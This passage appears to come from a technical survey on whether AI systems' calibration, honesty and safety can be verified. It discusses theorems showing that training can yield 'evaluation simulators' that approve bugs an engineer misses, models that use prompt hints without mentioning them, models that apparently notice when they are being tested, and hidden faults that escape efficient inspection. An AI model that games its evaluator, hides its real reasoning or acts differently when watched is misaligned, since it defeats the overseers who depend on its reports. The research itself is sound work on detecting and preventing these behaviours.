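Perdomo and Recht describe a further limit when outcomes arrive one at a time. Their method of correcting past errors also works for many groups, and it requires no prior knowledge and no assumption that the future resembles the past. With 100 overlapping groups and a million days, it guarantees that in a group containing half the days, the average forecast is within 2 percentage points of the frequency of rain on those days. Sandroni, Rann Smorodinsky and Vohra proved that some forecasting scheme can eventually satisfy all the rules that a computer program could apply.

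These results don't defeat multicalibration, because the forecaster in them does not stay ignorant. If the weather alternates and the groups include odd and even days, passing requires forecasts close to 0% on nearly all odd days and close to 100% on nearly all even ones. A forecaster that passes has found the pattern by correcting its errors. Under the slower pattern, a forecaster tested only on those two groups could still say 50% forever. To pass a multicalibration test, a forecaster therefore needs to know only the patterns that the test's groups can detect. The test also covers only past forecasts, so passing doesn't guarantee good forecasts if the weather pattern changes.

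### Predictions that an observer cannot refute

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes the same demand from the tester's side. A medical board audits a program that estimates each patient's probability of surviving for five years. The board receives a patient's file with an outcome, which is either what really happened or a random draw using the program's probability. The program passes if, for every test in a chosen family, the probability that the test returns "yes" differs by at most ε between real and simulated outcomes.

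The board can have four levels of access:

- It sees only files and outcomes.
- It also sees the program's prediction for each patient, which makes the requirement essentially equivalent to multicalibration.
- It can also run the program on any patient it likes, including invented ones.
- It can read the program's code.

At the lower two levels, there is always a predictor that passes the tests and is only moderately larger than they are. When the tests can run the program, even simple ones can be so demanding that, under standard assumptions about computation, no efficient predictor passes them in some cases. Dwork and colleagues see this as a reason to give auditors more than a list of past predictions. The result also means a specification can require more knowledge than any practical system can supply.

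Suppose half of the patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no efficient computation can determine from their files which patients are in which half. A program that outputs 50% for every patient then passes every efficient test. That prediction is far from the truth about each patient, but no one with limited computing power could do noticeably better.

Whether 50% shows ignorance also depends on what the file contains. If the scan is missing, neither the program nor the board may be able to tell the patients apart. Adding the scan gives the board new tests, which the same predictions may fail. Dwork and colleagues show how to update the predictor with the richer data instead of starting again.

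### What would settle the question

Bengio and colleagues require closeness to the posterior in addition to caution. Meeting that requirement does take knowledge, but checking it would take far too much computation. It is easier to check that a model does at least as well as an existing one. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that one can adjust any predictor to make it multicalibrated without increasing its squared distance from the true probabilities. A specification could therefore require a medical model to be calibrated on a thousand named groups and to have a Brier score at least as good as the best existing model's. A model that always says 50% would fail the second requirement if the existing model's predictions were more accurate than that. The specification would thus require knowledge as well as modesty, but only enough knowledge to match the existing model.

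It is less clear whether groups alone can set a high standard. *Scaffolding Sets* (2021) warns that a small multicalibration error does not guarantee high accuracy. We lack a collection of groups small enough to test with the available data, but rich enough that any predictor that passes must be close to the best possible for the task.

Researchers could look for such a collection in a simulated hospital, where they generate the patients and so know each one's true probability of disease. They could then calculate the best achievable Brier score, train predictors to satisfy more and more groups, and measure how far each predictor falls short of that score. If predictors that passed were still much worse than the best score, passing would require modest predictions but little knowledge. If the gap closed, researchers would still have to show that the same groups work for real patients, whose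 true probabilities nobody knows.

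## Whether behaviour reveals what a system believes

Calibration tests and scores compare a system's reports with what happens, so they can't show whether the system believes what it reports. Verifying that a model doesn't overstate its credence to please a user, for example, requires some way of finding out what it believes. The obvious method, rewarding good answers in training and then asking the model, is hard to make reliable. Paul Christiano and others described this difficulty in 2021 as the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, rewarding answers can't guarantee an honest system.

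### The weather reporter

The main example is an AI that reads weather reports and answers questions about them. Each report gives the temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The developers also want to know whether the sun was shining, which no instrument records.

Friedl and colleagues represent this with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. Its nodes are chance events, the agent's decisions and the reward. An arrow into a decision means that the agent has that information when it decides. In this case:

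- sunshine affects the three measurements;
- the measurements and the question go into the agent's answer;
- the measurements, the question and the answer determine the reward.

A variable is observable for an agent if it has an arrow into the agent's decision, and latent otherwise. The AI and the developers see the same reports, and sunshine is latent for both, though the AI may be much better at inferring it. But no arrow runs from sunshine to the reward, because the developers can check answers about temperature but not about sunshine.

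An answer is truthful if it gives the variable's actual value. It is honest if it gives the value that the agent considers most probable. Formally, the answer *y* is honest if

Pr_A(Y = *y* | observations) ≥ Pr_A(Y = *ŷ* | observations)

for every other possible value *ŷ*, where Pr_A is the probability according to the agent's own model of the world. If the AI gives sunshine a 70% probability, "sunny" is honest even if the day was cloudy. It would be equally honest at 51%, so this definition excludes lies but not overstated confidence. Friedl and colleagues note that agents who report credences would need a different definition.

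### When honest answers are true

An honest answer can be false because the speaker lacks information or has a bad model of the world. The paper illustrates both with a football referee. A referee who relies on linesmen with 99% accuracy will sometimes repeat their mistakes. Another has perfect linesmen but wrongly thinks they took bribes, and so overrules a correct call.

Theorem 4.1 concerns agents with neither problem. If the agent's observations always determine the answer, its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones above some level of capability. Capability here means earning close to the highest possible reward however the environment changes. If the wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind", a capable weather reporter stops relying on it and infers the wind from the other measurements. The proof uses an earlier result that an agent this adaptable must have a nearly accurate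 causal model of its environment.

The condition on observations is demanding. Friedl and colleagues define it as being in a position to guess correctly, but prove that it holds exactly when the observations give one value a probability of 1, which a patient's file rarely does. Rewarding true answers can encourage honesty in more cases, because an agent rewarded for being right does best by giving its best guess. But this requires an evaluator who knows the right answers.

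### The code reviewer

Suppose an AI learns to judge code from the labels of a human engineer, who never notices overflow bugs, where a number becomes too large for its storage. The training set has 100 snippets:

| Code | Snippets | Engineer's label | Honest answer | Imitation of the engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Obvious bug | 30 | Faulty | Faulty | Faulty |
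| Overflow bug | 10 | Correct | Faulty | Correct |

An honest AI that recognises all the bugs agrees with the engineer 90 times and earns 90 points, while an AI that predicts the engineer's label earns 100. Friedl and colleagues call an AI of the second kind an evaluation simulator. Their Theorem 5.1 states that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. A mistake is learnable if the agent's best guess about the evaluator's verdict, given what it sees, differs from its best guess about the truth. Random mistakes don't have this effect. If the engineer mislabelled a random tenth of the snippets, no policy would have a higher expected score than the honest one.

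The developers might respond by removing the ten snippets with overflow bugs. The engineer's labels are then all correct, and both AIs earn 90 points out of 90. They differ only in use, when someone submits code with an overflow bug and the simulator approves it. Theorem 5.2 generalises this case. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in another situation, and training does not distinguish between agents that are capable on the training data, then training may produce the simulator.

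The theorem depends mostly on this indifference. If training may produce any agent with a perfect score, it follows almost immediately that it may produce a dishonest one. The theorem doesn't establish how likely that is. Real training algorithms are more likely to produce some networks than others with the same score, and the theorem wouldn't apply to a developer who could show that theirs tends to produce honest ones, or who could reward the agent's internal reasoning directly. It does show that a perfect record on correctly labelled examples is not enough to guarantee an honest agent.

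Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables. This makes the developers' task easier, so it hardly weakens the warning in Theorem 5.2, but it limits the reassurance in Theorem 4.1. If nothing in the agent's model corresponds to "sunshine", it is unclear what an honest answer about sunshine would be. Theorems 4.1 and 5.1 also assume that the agent's answer affects its reward only directly, not by changing the world.

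### Why LawZero expects a different result

Friedl and colleagues say their results also apply to systems that are not agents, including the 2025 version of LawZero's Scientist AI. In their July 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues argue that their predictor partly avoids the problem. The two arguments start from different premises. Francis Rhys Ward is an author of both papers.

One difference is that Friedl and colleagues use the engineer's verdict to determine the reward, while LawZero's training data would record that the engineer said the code was correct and treat "the code is correct" as a separate statement whose truth is unknown. A predictor could then give 95% to "the engineer will approve this code" and 5% to "the code is correct" without penalty. That removes the pressure towards imitation in Theorem 5.1, as long as nobody records the engineer's verdict as an established fact.

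The other difference is the training objective, which Bengio and colleagues require to be lowest for the Bayesian posterior alone. Predictors that match the same records would therefore not all score equally well. But the objective can score answers about unobserved statements only by how well they fit with the rest. If the records include crashes of code that engineers approved, a predictor that treats "correct" as meaning "approved" will explain them poorly. If a kind of bug has never caused a recorded crash, LawZero depends on the predictor generalising the ordinary meaning of "correct" to it. Theorem 5.2 therefore identifies what a concrete version of the objective would have to achieve, but doesn't refute the design.

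Friedl and colleagues judge honesty by comparing an answer with the agent's beliefs, while LawZero compares it with the posterior. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a network might have internal representations it can't express as statements, but argue that their safety guarantee doesn't depend on eliciting them.

### When an internal state counts as a belief

If answers are not enough, researchers can look inside the network. They often use a probe, a small separate model that reads the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, and predicts something such as whether a statement is true. But a probe can find a pattern that goes with truth without being what the network believes. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for calling an internal state belief-like, each of which a state can meet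 to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right about questions on which the model should have true beliefs.
- Coherence: it respects logic and probability, and survives rewording.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading it works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model relies on it in producing its output, so changing it changes what the model does.

A probe can be accurate without detecting truth. An earlier probe was more than 80% accurate on common facts such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to 40–60%, even after some training on negations. People can also test accuracy only on statements they already know to be true or false, and many other properties coincide with truth there. As in the code reviewer example, the probe might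 have learned one of those properties instead, such as whether most Westerners believe the statement.

Later probes have the same difficulty. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that a truth probe may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. Checking a probe against the model's own answers is also unreliable. In one experiment, researchers interrupted a guessing game to ask a model which secret it had chosen. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) objects that the wording of the question can change the answer, so the answer may not reveal an earlier choice.

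### How much probes add

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, 1,200 logical conclusions to check. Half were valid, and the model answered "yes" every time. A probe nevertheless distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96, meaning there was a 96% chance that it would score a randomly chosen valid conclusion higher than a randomly chosen invalid one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

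Most of this apparently hidden knowledge was already in the output. Before choosing a word, the model scores each option, and the gap between its scores for "yes" and "no" distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.89. If "yes" leads by about 6 points for valid conclusions and 4 for invalid ones, the model will always say "yes", but requiring a lead of 5 separates the two. One such correction raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's advantage over the scores was only 0.008.

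A model may still know things that its behaviour doesn't reveal. When the same researchers asked where an ant would end up after a short series of moves, the probe had an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.59 for the model's scores. On longer routes neither did much better than chance, which suggests that the model had not worked out the answer.

Other measurements of what probes add vary with the task:

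- *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added hidden states to an error detector that already used the model's outputs. AUC rose by 0.002–0.004 on a task where the detector was already close to perfect, and by 0.03–0.06 on multiple-choice questions.
- *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states improved predictions of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points over features of the prompt, which was within the noise.
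- *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) separated questions that a model knew from ones it got wrong in all eight attempts, before it had written a word. AUC was 0.95 for an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.89 for one with 31 billion. The test left out the harder cases in between.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* gives a reason to expect probes to detect correctness only weakly. A model decides whether to refuse a question, so something inside it must encode that decision. But whether its answer is correct depends on the world, and the model need not represent that. A probe can at best reveal what the model believes, and a mistaken belief may look the same inside the network as knowledge.

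### Doubt that models encode but do not express

*TRAPSBench* tests a belief that a model should be able to form from what is in front of it, namely that the evidence is insufficient. It has 1,404 pairs of simulated physics videos and questions. One version of each pair is answerable. In the other, a wall hides the outcome, the video stops before dice settle, or the question asks about something that doesn't exist. The score is

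accuracy × (abstention when unanswerable − abstention when answerable),

or 0 if the difference is negative. A model that is right on 70% of answerable questions, and abstains on 40% of unanswerable ones and 2% of answerable ones, scores 0.7 × 0.38, or about 0.27. Always abstaining and never abstaining both score 0.

Of 16 models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best scored 0.292. When the prompt told the models to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, the best score rose to 0.568. The models could therefore often recognise missing evidence, but did not act on it unprompted.

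Probes of one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, support this. A probe trained on videos with hidden outcomes recognised impossible questions about fully visible videos with an AUC of 0.91, so it was not just detecting walls. Results were similar for only the cases where the model had confidently made up an answer. Other combinations of training and test data transferred less well, with AUCs as low as 0.57, so the signal only partly meets the standard of uniformity.

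The researchers also tested whether the model uses this signal. While the model processed answerable videos, they added the average difference between its activations on unanswerable and answerable cases. With the prompt that allowed "I don't know", abstention rose from 11% to 54%. With the ordinary prompt, it rose only from 0% to 1%, though in another model, LLaVA-Video-7B, it rose from 13% to 50% with that prompt. This is good evidence that the signal influences abstention, but weaker evidence of a belief, because the intervention could just make the model more inclined to decline to answer.

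### Translating activations into words

A probe detects only what it was trained to detect. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Both copies are trained on how closely the reconstruction matches the original, and the best versions recover 60–80% of the variation between activations.

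Written descriptions of a model's activations can be informative. When Claude Opus 4.6 was partway through a rhyme, the descriptions indicated that it planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, converted the change back into numbers, and added those to the model's activations. The rhyme changed to match about half the time. But descriptions can also include made-up details, such as a king whom the text never mentions. And when they suggest that a model suspects a test, nobody can directly check whether it does, because the model's "underlying beliefs are unobservable". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found indirect evidence. Such descriptions were more common on test conversations than on real ones, and became less common when the tests were made more realistic.

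*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tests descriptions of a model's activations on questions with known answers. Qwen3-8B usually identified a writer's native language or a book's period more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. The descriptions therefore revealed information that the model did not report when asked. Longer training made some of these results worse, even as reconstruction of the activations kept improving. A description can improve reconstruction by repeating the text, without giving an auditor any new information.

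Activation oracles, which answer questions about another model's activations, have similar faults. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, report invented and vague answers, and say that oracles are hard to evaluate because they may recover the original text from the activations and answer from that. The answers also carry no sign of how certain they are, as *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) notes, so an oracle used to detect unwarranted confidence in another model can have the same fault.

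### Whether stated reasoning is the reasoning used

Many models write out their reasoning before answering, which seems to reveal what they believe. The written reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines faithfulness as information flowing from the prompt through the reasoning to the answer. Reasoning is unfaithful if, for example, a misleading hint in the prompt changes the answer but the reasoning barely changes and never mentions the hint. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews several experiments in which models used hints without mentioning them or kept writing long after settling on an answer. It also cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to solve the problem.

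A model's reasoning can also contain doubts that its answer leaves out. *TRAPSBench* sampled about 100 made-up answers per model and found such doubts in the reasoning behind 17–24% of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on unanswerable cases 4–13 percentage points more often when allowed to reason. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL expressed doubt most often, yet on one set of impossible questions it abstained 72% of the time, compared with 82% for the version without reasoning.

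Reading activations may not reveal the influence of a hint either. Bazzani and Mossing tested this on Qwen3-8B. They showed it 30 questions with a black square beside the right option, then one with the square beside a wrong option. They removed the hint to see whether it had caused the model's error, and checked whether descriptions of the activations revealed this. Performance stopped improving after the first fifth of training, and none of their changes to the method helped. They suggest activations may contain little information about what a model would have done under other circumstances.

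Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasoning drives its behaviour by changing the circumstances. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with their own statements, describes altering the factors the model cited as decisive and checking whether its behaviour changes as the reasoning implies. Other tests edit the reasoning itself, or remove the knowledge behind one step from the network's weights. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found these two kinds of test related but asymmetric, so a model that improves on one may not improve equally on the other.

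If a medical model's stated reason for a diagnosis is a high potassium reading, a tester can lower the reading and see whether the diagnosis changes. If the diagnosis stays the same, the explanation was wrong. If it changes, potassium mattered, but a hint from the user may have mattered too, and the tester would discover that only by thinking to remove the hint.

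## Whether every possible input can be covered

Verifiers can already prove claims about every input to a small network, and such proofs don't depend on a tester thinking of the right change to try. Complexity theory, which studies how the work a problem requires grows with its size, can show what any verifier could achieve, including ones nobody has built yet.

Proving that a property holds for every input means proving that no input violates it, so most of the results below are about deciding whether a violation exists.

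### Turning a logic puzzle into a network

Suppose switches a, b and c can each be on (1) or off (0). At least one must be on, and at least one must be off. A small ReLU network can represent this puzzle by adding up these terms:

- 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c), which is 1 if some switch is on and 0 if none is;
- 1 − ReLU(a + b + c − 2), which is 1 if some switch is off and 0 if none is;
- ReLU(a − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − a), which is 0.5 if a is exactly 0 or 1 and less if it is in between, and the same for b and c.

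The inputs can be any numbers from 0 to 1. The output reaches its highest possible value, 3.5, only if every input is 0 or 1 and both conditions hold. Inputs of 1, 0 and 0 give 3.5, inputs of 0, 0 and 0 give 2.5, and inputs of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 give 2. Proving that the output always stays below 3.5 would therefore mean proving that the puzzle has no solution.

The same recipe works for any 3SAT puzzle, which can have any number of switches and any list of conditions that each involve three of them. With 300 switches and 1,000 conditions, the network has 1,600 ReLU units, and there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ ways to set the switches. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would also solve every 3SAT puzzle quickly.

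Most computer scientists believe that no fast method can solve every instance of 3SAT, because 3SAT is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time, meaning that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and a polynomial-time method for any one of them would give a polynomial-time method for every problem in NP.

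Katz and colleagues, who introduced the Reluplex verifier, also proposed a reduction from 3SAT. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) examines the building blocks of that reduction. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves that reachability is still NP-hard (at least as hard as everything in NP) for networks with one hidden layer and one output, like the one above. It is also NP-hard if each ReLU unit has only one input.

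It is harder to certify that a property holds for every input than to certify that it fails. One input that breaks the property is a short certificate of failure, which anyone can check by running the network. Bollig notes that deciding whether a property holds for all inputs is coNP-complete. For problems in coNP, a "no" answer has a short certificate, but a "yes" answer may not.

### Texts of any length

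A ReLU network has a fixed number of inputs, but a transformer can read texts of different lengths. The difficulty of verifying it depends on which texts the proof must cover and how precisely the network stores numbers:

| Type of transformer | Texts to cover | Difficulty of deciding whether any text produces a given output |
|---|---|---|
| General | Up to a stated length | NP-complete |
| Fixed precision | Any length | NEXPTIME-hard |
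| Unique hard attention | Any length | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Softmax attention, unlimited precision | Any length | Undecidable |

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange proved the results for limited length and for fixed precision in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024). If the length is limited, checking a suspected violation only requires running the network on one text. Without a limit, the shortest violation may be exponentially long. NEXPTIME is the class of problems whose solutions take at most exponential time to check. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve a NEXPTIME-hard problem, which is widely believed but not proven for NP-complete problems.

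Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, study a simplified transformer with unique hard attention. Each position attends only to the position with the highest score, whereas the softmax attention in ordinary language models spreads attention over many positions. They prove that deciding whether two of these simplified transformers accept exactly the same texts is EXPSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with an exponential amount of memory. A company would face this problem if it replaced a network with a smaller one and wanted proof that no verdict would change.

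The problem is so hard because a small transformer can check a very long count. In one of the paper's examples, a transformer accepts only texts made of 16 blocks numbered in binary from 0000 to 1111, with a letter and a separator after each number. Each separator attends to the previous one, and the network checks that the number has gone up by one. The shortest text it accepts has 16 × 6 = 96 symbols. With 14 binary digits instead of four, the shortest would have 16,384 × 16 = 262,144 symbols.

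A transformer can also compare each block with the last block that had the same number, which lets it check a table row by row. Bergsträßer and colleagues use this to build a series of transformers whose size grows only polynomially with *n*, while the shortest text each one accepts has at least 2^(2ⁿ) symbols. For *n* = 10, that is more than 10³⁰⁸ symbols, so a tester would conclude that the network rejects everything.

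With unlimited precision, the problem becomes undecidable, which means that no program can give the right answer in every case, however long it runs. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025), in *The Counting Power of Transformers*, prove this for softmax transformers with only two attention layers. They show that transformers can test polynomial equations in the number of times each token occurs. A transformer could, for instance, accept a text only if it contains at least one *b* and

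(number of *a*s)² − 61 × (number of *b*s)² = 1.

The shortest such text has 1,766,319,049 *a*s and 226,153,980 *b*s. Mathematicians have a method for solving this type of equation. But Yuri Matiyasevich proved that no program can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a whole-number solution, so no verifier can handle every transformer of this kind.

Changing the architecture may reduce the difficulty without removing it. State-space models, an alternative to transformers, read a text by updating an internal state of fixed size. In *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, Alsmann and Lange (2025) prove that the same question is undecidable for these models with unlimited precision and NP-complete for texts of limited length. For one common design with constant precision, it is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable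 with a polynomial amount of memory.

### Rice's theorem

In 1951, Henry Gordon Rice proved a more general result about all computer programs. A property of a program is semantic if it depends only on what the program computes, not on how it is written. Rice showed that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program has a given semantic property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

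For example, no program can tell whether an arbitrary program sorts lists correctly. Suppose a checker could. Take any program P, and write a new program that runs P and, once P stops, sorts the list it was given. The new program sorts correctly if and only if P stops, so the checker would reveal whether P stops. But Turing proved that no program can determine this in every case.

The theorem rules out a single checker that works for all programs. People can still prove a particular program correct, as the researchers who repaired TimSort did. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to a fixed network with a finite number of possible inputs. A network that takes ten 16-bit numbers has 2¹⁶⁰, or about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸, possible inputs, and a program could in principle try them all. Bollig proves that even if the inputs are exact real numbers, a program can decide any property of a ReLU network expressible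 in linear inequalities and ordinary logic.

A language model that writes out its reasoning is more like a general program, because it can use its own text as memory. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves that idealised softmax transformers can carry out any computation if they can write unlimited text and have information about the relative positions of tokens. Rice's theorem therefore applies to these idealised models.

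Real models can use only a limited amount of text at once, so the number of possible inputs is finite. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a limit of a million tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible texts, far too many to try. The limit does exclude failures that occur only on longer texts, such as one of 10³⁰⁸ symbols. The NP-completeness result is therefore more relevant to these models than the results about texts of any length.

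### Soundness, generality and tractability

Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, combines several of these limits in one argument. An aligned system is one that reliably pursues the objectives people intend. The paper argues that no procedure for certifying alignment can have all of these properties:

- soundness: it never certifies a misaligned system;
- generality: it covers every possible input and certifies every aligned system;
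- tractability: it finishes in polynomial time.

According to the paper, a procedure can have any two of soundness, generality and speed. For example, a slow procedure can be sound and general, and a fast one can be sound on a restricted set of inputs. The paper argues that computational, representational and informational barriers prevent a procedure from having all three.

The computational barrier restates Rice's theorem and the NP-hardness of verifying ReLU networks. Agarwal acknowledges that the component results are well established and presents the framework that unifies them as the contribution.

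The argument for the representational barrier starts from the fact that reordering the units in a layer, and adjusting the next layer to match, changes a network's internal numbers but not its outputs. The paper assumes that two networks can compute the same function even though only one is aligned, in which case a verifier that treats them alike would be wrong about one of them. As evidence for this assumption, the paper cites game-playing agents that learned to reach the end of a level instead of the coin, after training on levels where the coin was always at the end. But such an agent behaves differently from a coin-seeking agent when the coin is elsewhere, so the two do not compute the same function.

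The theorem's conditions also contradict each other. One requires alignment to depend only on what a network computes, while another requires it to differ between networks that compute the same thing. No definition of alignment can satisfy both, so the combined theorem does not establish a new limit.

The informational barrier is that a fast verifier can try only finitely many inputs, and two networks can agree on all of those but differ elsewhere. This limits a tester who sees only outputs. But the paper's verifier receives the network itself, so it can use the weights to bound the output for infinitely many inputs at once, for example with interval arithmetic.

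The revised version of May 2026 has a new title and two theorems. It replaces generality with completeness, the requirement to certify every system that meets the specification. The second theorem's proof still assumes that the verifier has access only to the network's answers to the verifier's queries.

Completeness is the more useful property to single out, because restricting the inputs doesn't necessarily make verification fast. The switch network's inputs are already restricted to numbers from 0 to 1, and large networks of that kind are still hard to verify. A verifier can be sound and fast and still cover every input if it is allowed to return "unknown". Interval bounds work this way, but they fail to prove some true properties. For ReLU networks, the well-supported part of the argument is that no verifier can be sound, complete and fast on every network, assuming NP-complete problems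 have no fast solution. This follows directly from the older hardness result.

### Whether the hardest cases matter

A problem can be hard in general but easy in most cases that people care about. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) is pessimistic about general guarantees but accepts that worst-case results do not make every restricted system hard to verify. For example, the winner of the 2026 verification competition answered most of the questions even though the problem is NP-hard.

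That record doesn't show that large language models are easy cases. The same verifier left many questions about tiny vision transformers unanswered, and many of its proofs covered only small changes to particular images. A dishonest builder could also create hard cases on purpose, because cryptographic results imply that some faults can escape every efficient inspection. Großmann describes similar work showing that no efficient filter can distinguish certain harmful prompts from harmless ones.

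An honest builder can instead try to make verification easier. In the transformers that Bergsträßer and colleagues study, the difficulty depends partly on how ties between equal attention scores are broken. If every layer attends only to earlier positions and breaks ties in favor of the latest, deciding whether the network accepts any text is still EXPSPACE-hard, because each separator can attend to the one just before it. If ties go to the earliest position instead, the problem is no harder than NEXPTIME, which is still far from practical. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for other types of transformer that cannot encode large counters. It is also unclear whether training produces transformers with such counters.

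*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) presents a narrower approach, which is to design transformers so that a solver can check claims about circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular task. One such claim is that a circuit makes the same decisions as a readable program on every input in a declared domain. If a proposed explanation of the circuit is wrong, the solver can return a counterexample. When the circuit is too hard to encode, the solver checks a simpler stand-in, and the result applies to the circuit only if the stand-in matches it. The goal is not to verify whole language models.

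Even networks with a single hidden layer are hard to verify, so restricting a network's shape is not enough to make it easy to verify. The builder also has to find weights that allow a short proof, which can reduce performance, as it did for some of the competition's image classifiers.

The builder could also supply the proof. For a large network, the builder could spend months looking for a proof that the customer could check in an hour.

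But a short proof may not exist. Most computer scientists believe that NP and coNP are different. If they are, then in any proof system whose proofs can be checked quickly, some true properties of ReLU networks have no proof of polynomial length. For softmax transformers with unlimited precision, any sound proof system leaves some true properties with no proof at all. Whether a property holds is undecidable for these transformers, but if every true property had a proof, a program could decide it by searching for a violation and a proof at the same time until it found one.

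These limits are less discouraging for a builder than for someone who has to verify whatever network they receive. A builder who can't find a proof for one network can discard it and train another, and needs only one useful network with a proof. This is the best reason to think worst-case hardness may not be decisive. So far, though, proofs about trained networks have been difficult even for small ones, as Gross and colleagues found with single-layer transformers.

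An experiment could measure how quickly the difficulty of a proof grows with the size of the network. Researchers could train transformers with 100,000, one million and ten million parameters to estimate the risk of a disease from a written list of test results. If they generated the data from a known formula, they could calculate the correct posterior for every list. They would then have to prove that each network's estimate is within five percentage points of the posterior for every list up to a stated length. They could use any architecture and training method that kept the network accurate.

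If proof length grew roughly in proportion to network size, worst-case hardness would not be the main obstacle, at least for tasks with a formula for the right answer. If it grew a thousandfold with each tenfold increase in size, a network with ten billion parameters would need a proof a billion times as long as one with ten million. A failed search for short proofs would be harder to interpret, because another network design might still have one. To rule that out, researchers would need a theorem showing that every network accurate enough for the task needs a long proof.

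## How much a reliable reasoner must leave unanswered

A verifier that may return "unknown" can avoid false verdicts, but it then fails to prove some true properties. Any reasoner can make the same tradeoff by abstaining. A system that never answers makes no false claims but is useless, so how much a system loses by abstaining depends on how many questions it could have answered correctly but left open.

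### Learning without making mistakes

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, study learners that may say "I don't know" only a limited number of times. In their framework, KWIK (short for "knows what it knows"), an adversary chooses a rule from a list that the learner has, then asks a series of questions about it. The learner has to meet two requirements:

- Every answer it gives must be within ε of the truth. One worse answer makes the whole run a failure, and the probability of a failed run must be at most δ.
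- The number of times it says "I don't know" must stay below a fixed bound, however many questions the adversary asks.

Each time the learner says "I don't know", it gets to observe the outcome.

In one of the paper's examples, a bar's regulars include an instigator, who starts a fight whenever he is there, unless the peacemaker is there too. The owner wants a learner to predict fights without being told who is who. Suppose the regulars are Ali, Bea and Cal, which gives six possible combinations of instigator and peacemaker. If Ali and Bea come in without Cal, there will be a fight only if Cal is the peacemaker, so the learner outputs "I don't know". If a fight breaks out, Cal must be the peacemaker, and the learner can predict peace for any group that includes him. If Ali then comes in alone, the learner has to output "I don't know" again, and the outcome shows whether Ali or Bea is the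 instigator.

Every "I don't know" eliminates at least one combination. With ten regulars there are 90 combinations, so the learner says "I don't know" at most 89 times. If it memorised the outcome for each group separately, it might have to say so 1,024 times.

For other rules, a learner that must avoid all mistakes may have to leave a huge number of cases unanswered. Suppose patients have a disease exactly when they have every sign on an unknown list, drawn from 40 possible signs. A learner that may make mistakes can guess "healthy" whenever it is unsure. Each wrong guess reveals an ill patient, and any sign that this patient lacks can't be on the list, so the learner makes about 40 mistakes at most. A KWIK learner must say "I don't know" instead of guessing. If healthy patients keep arriving, each with a different set of 20 signs, the next patient's signs could still be exactly the ones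 on the list, so the learner might have to say "I don't know" about 138 billion times.

Randomness increases the number of questions a reliable reasoner must leave unanswered. The paper's method outputs "I don't know" 738 times to estimate a coin's probability of heads to within 5 percentage points, with at most a 5% risk of failure.

The KWIK guarantee covers a learning algorithm, and it assumes that the true rule is on the learner's list. If it isn't, the learner must still eventually stop outputting "I don't know", but its answers may be wrong. Nobody has a list of rules for interpreting patients' files that is sure to include the right one.

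### A question that a trusted system cannot answer

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that some questions stay out of reach however much a system learns. They define three properties:

- A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may abstain.
- A group of people trusts a system if they assume that it is accurate.
- A system is human-level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

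No system can have all three. The proof adapts the arguments of Turing and of Kurt Gödel, who showed that any sufficiently rich formal system leaves some true statements unproved. Suppose a system A judges whether programs always stop, and someone writes this program:

```
program G:
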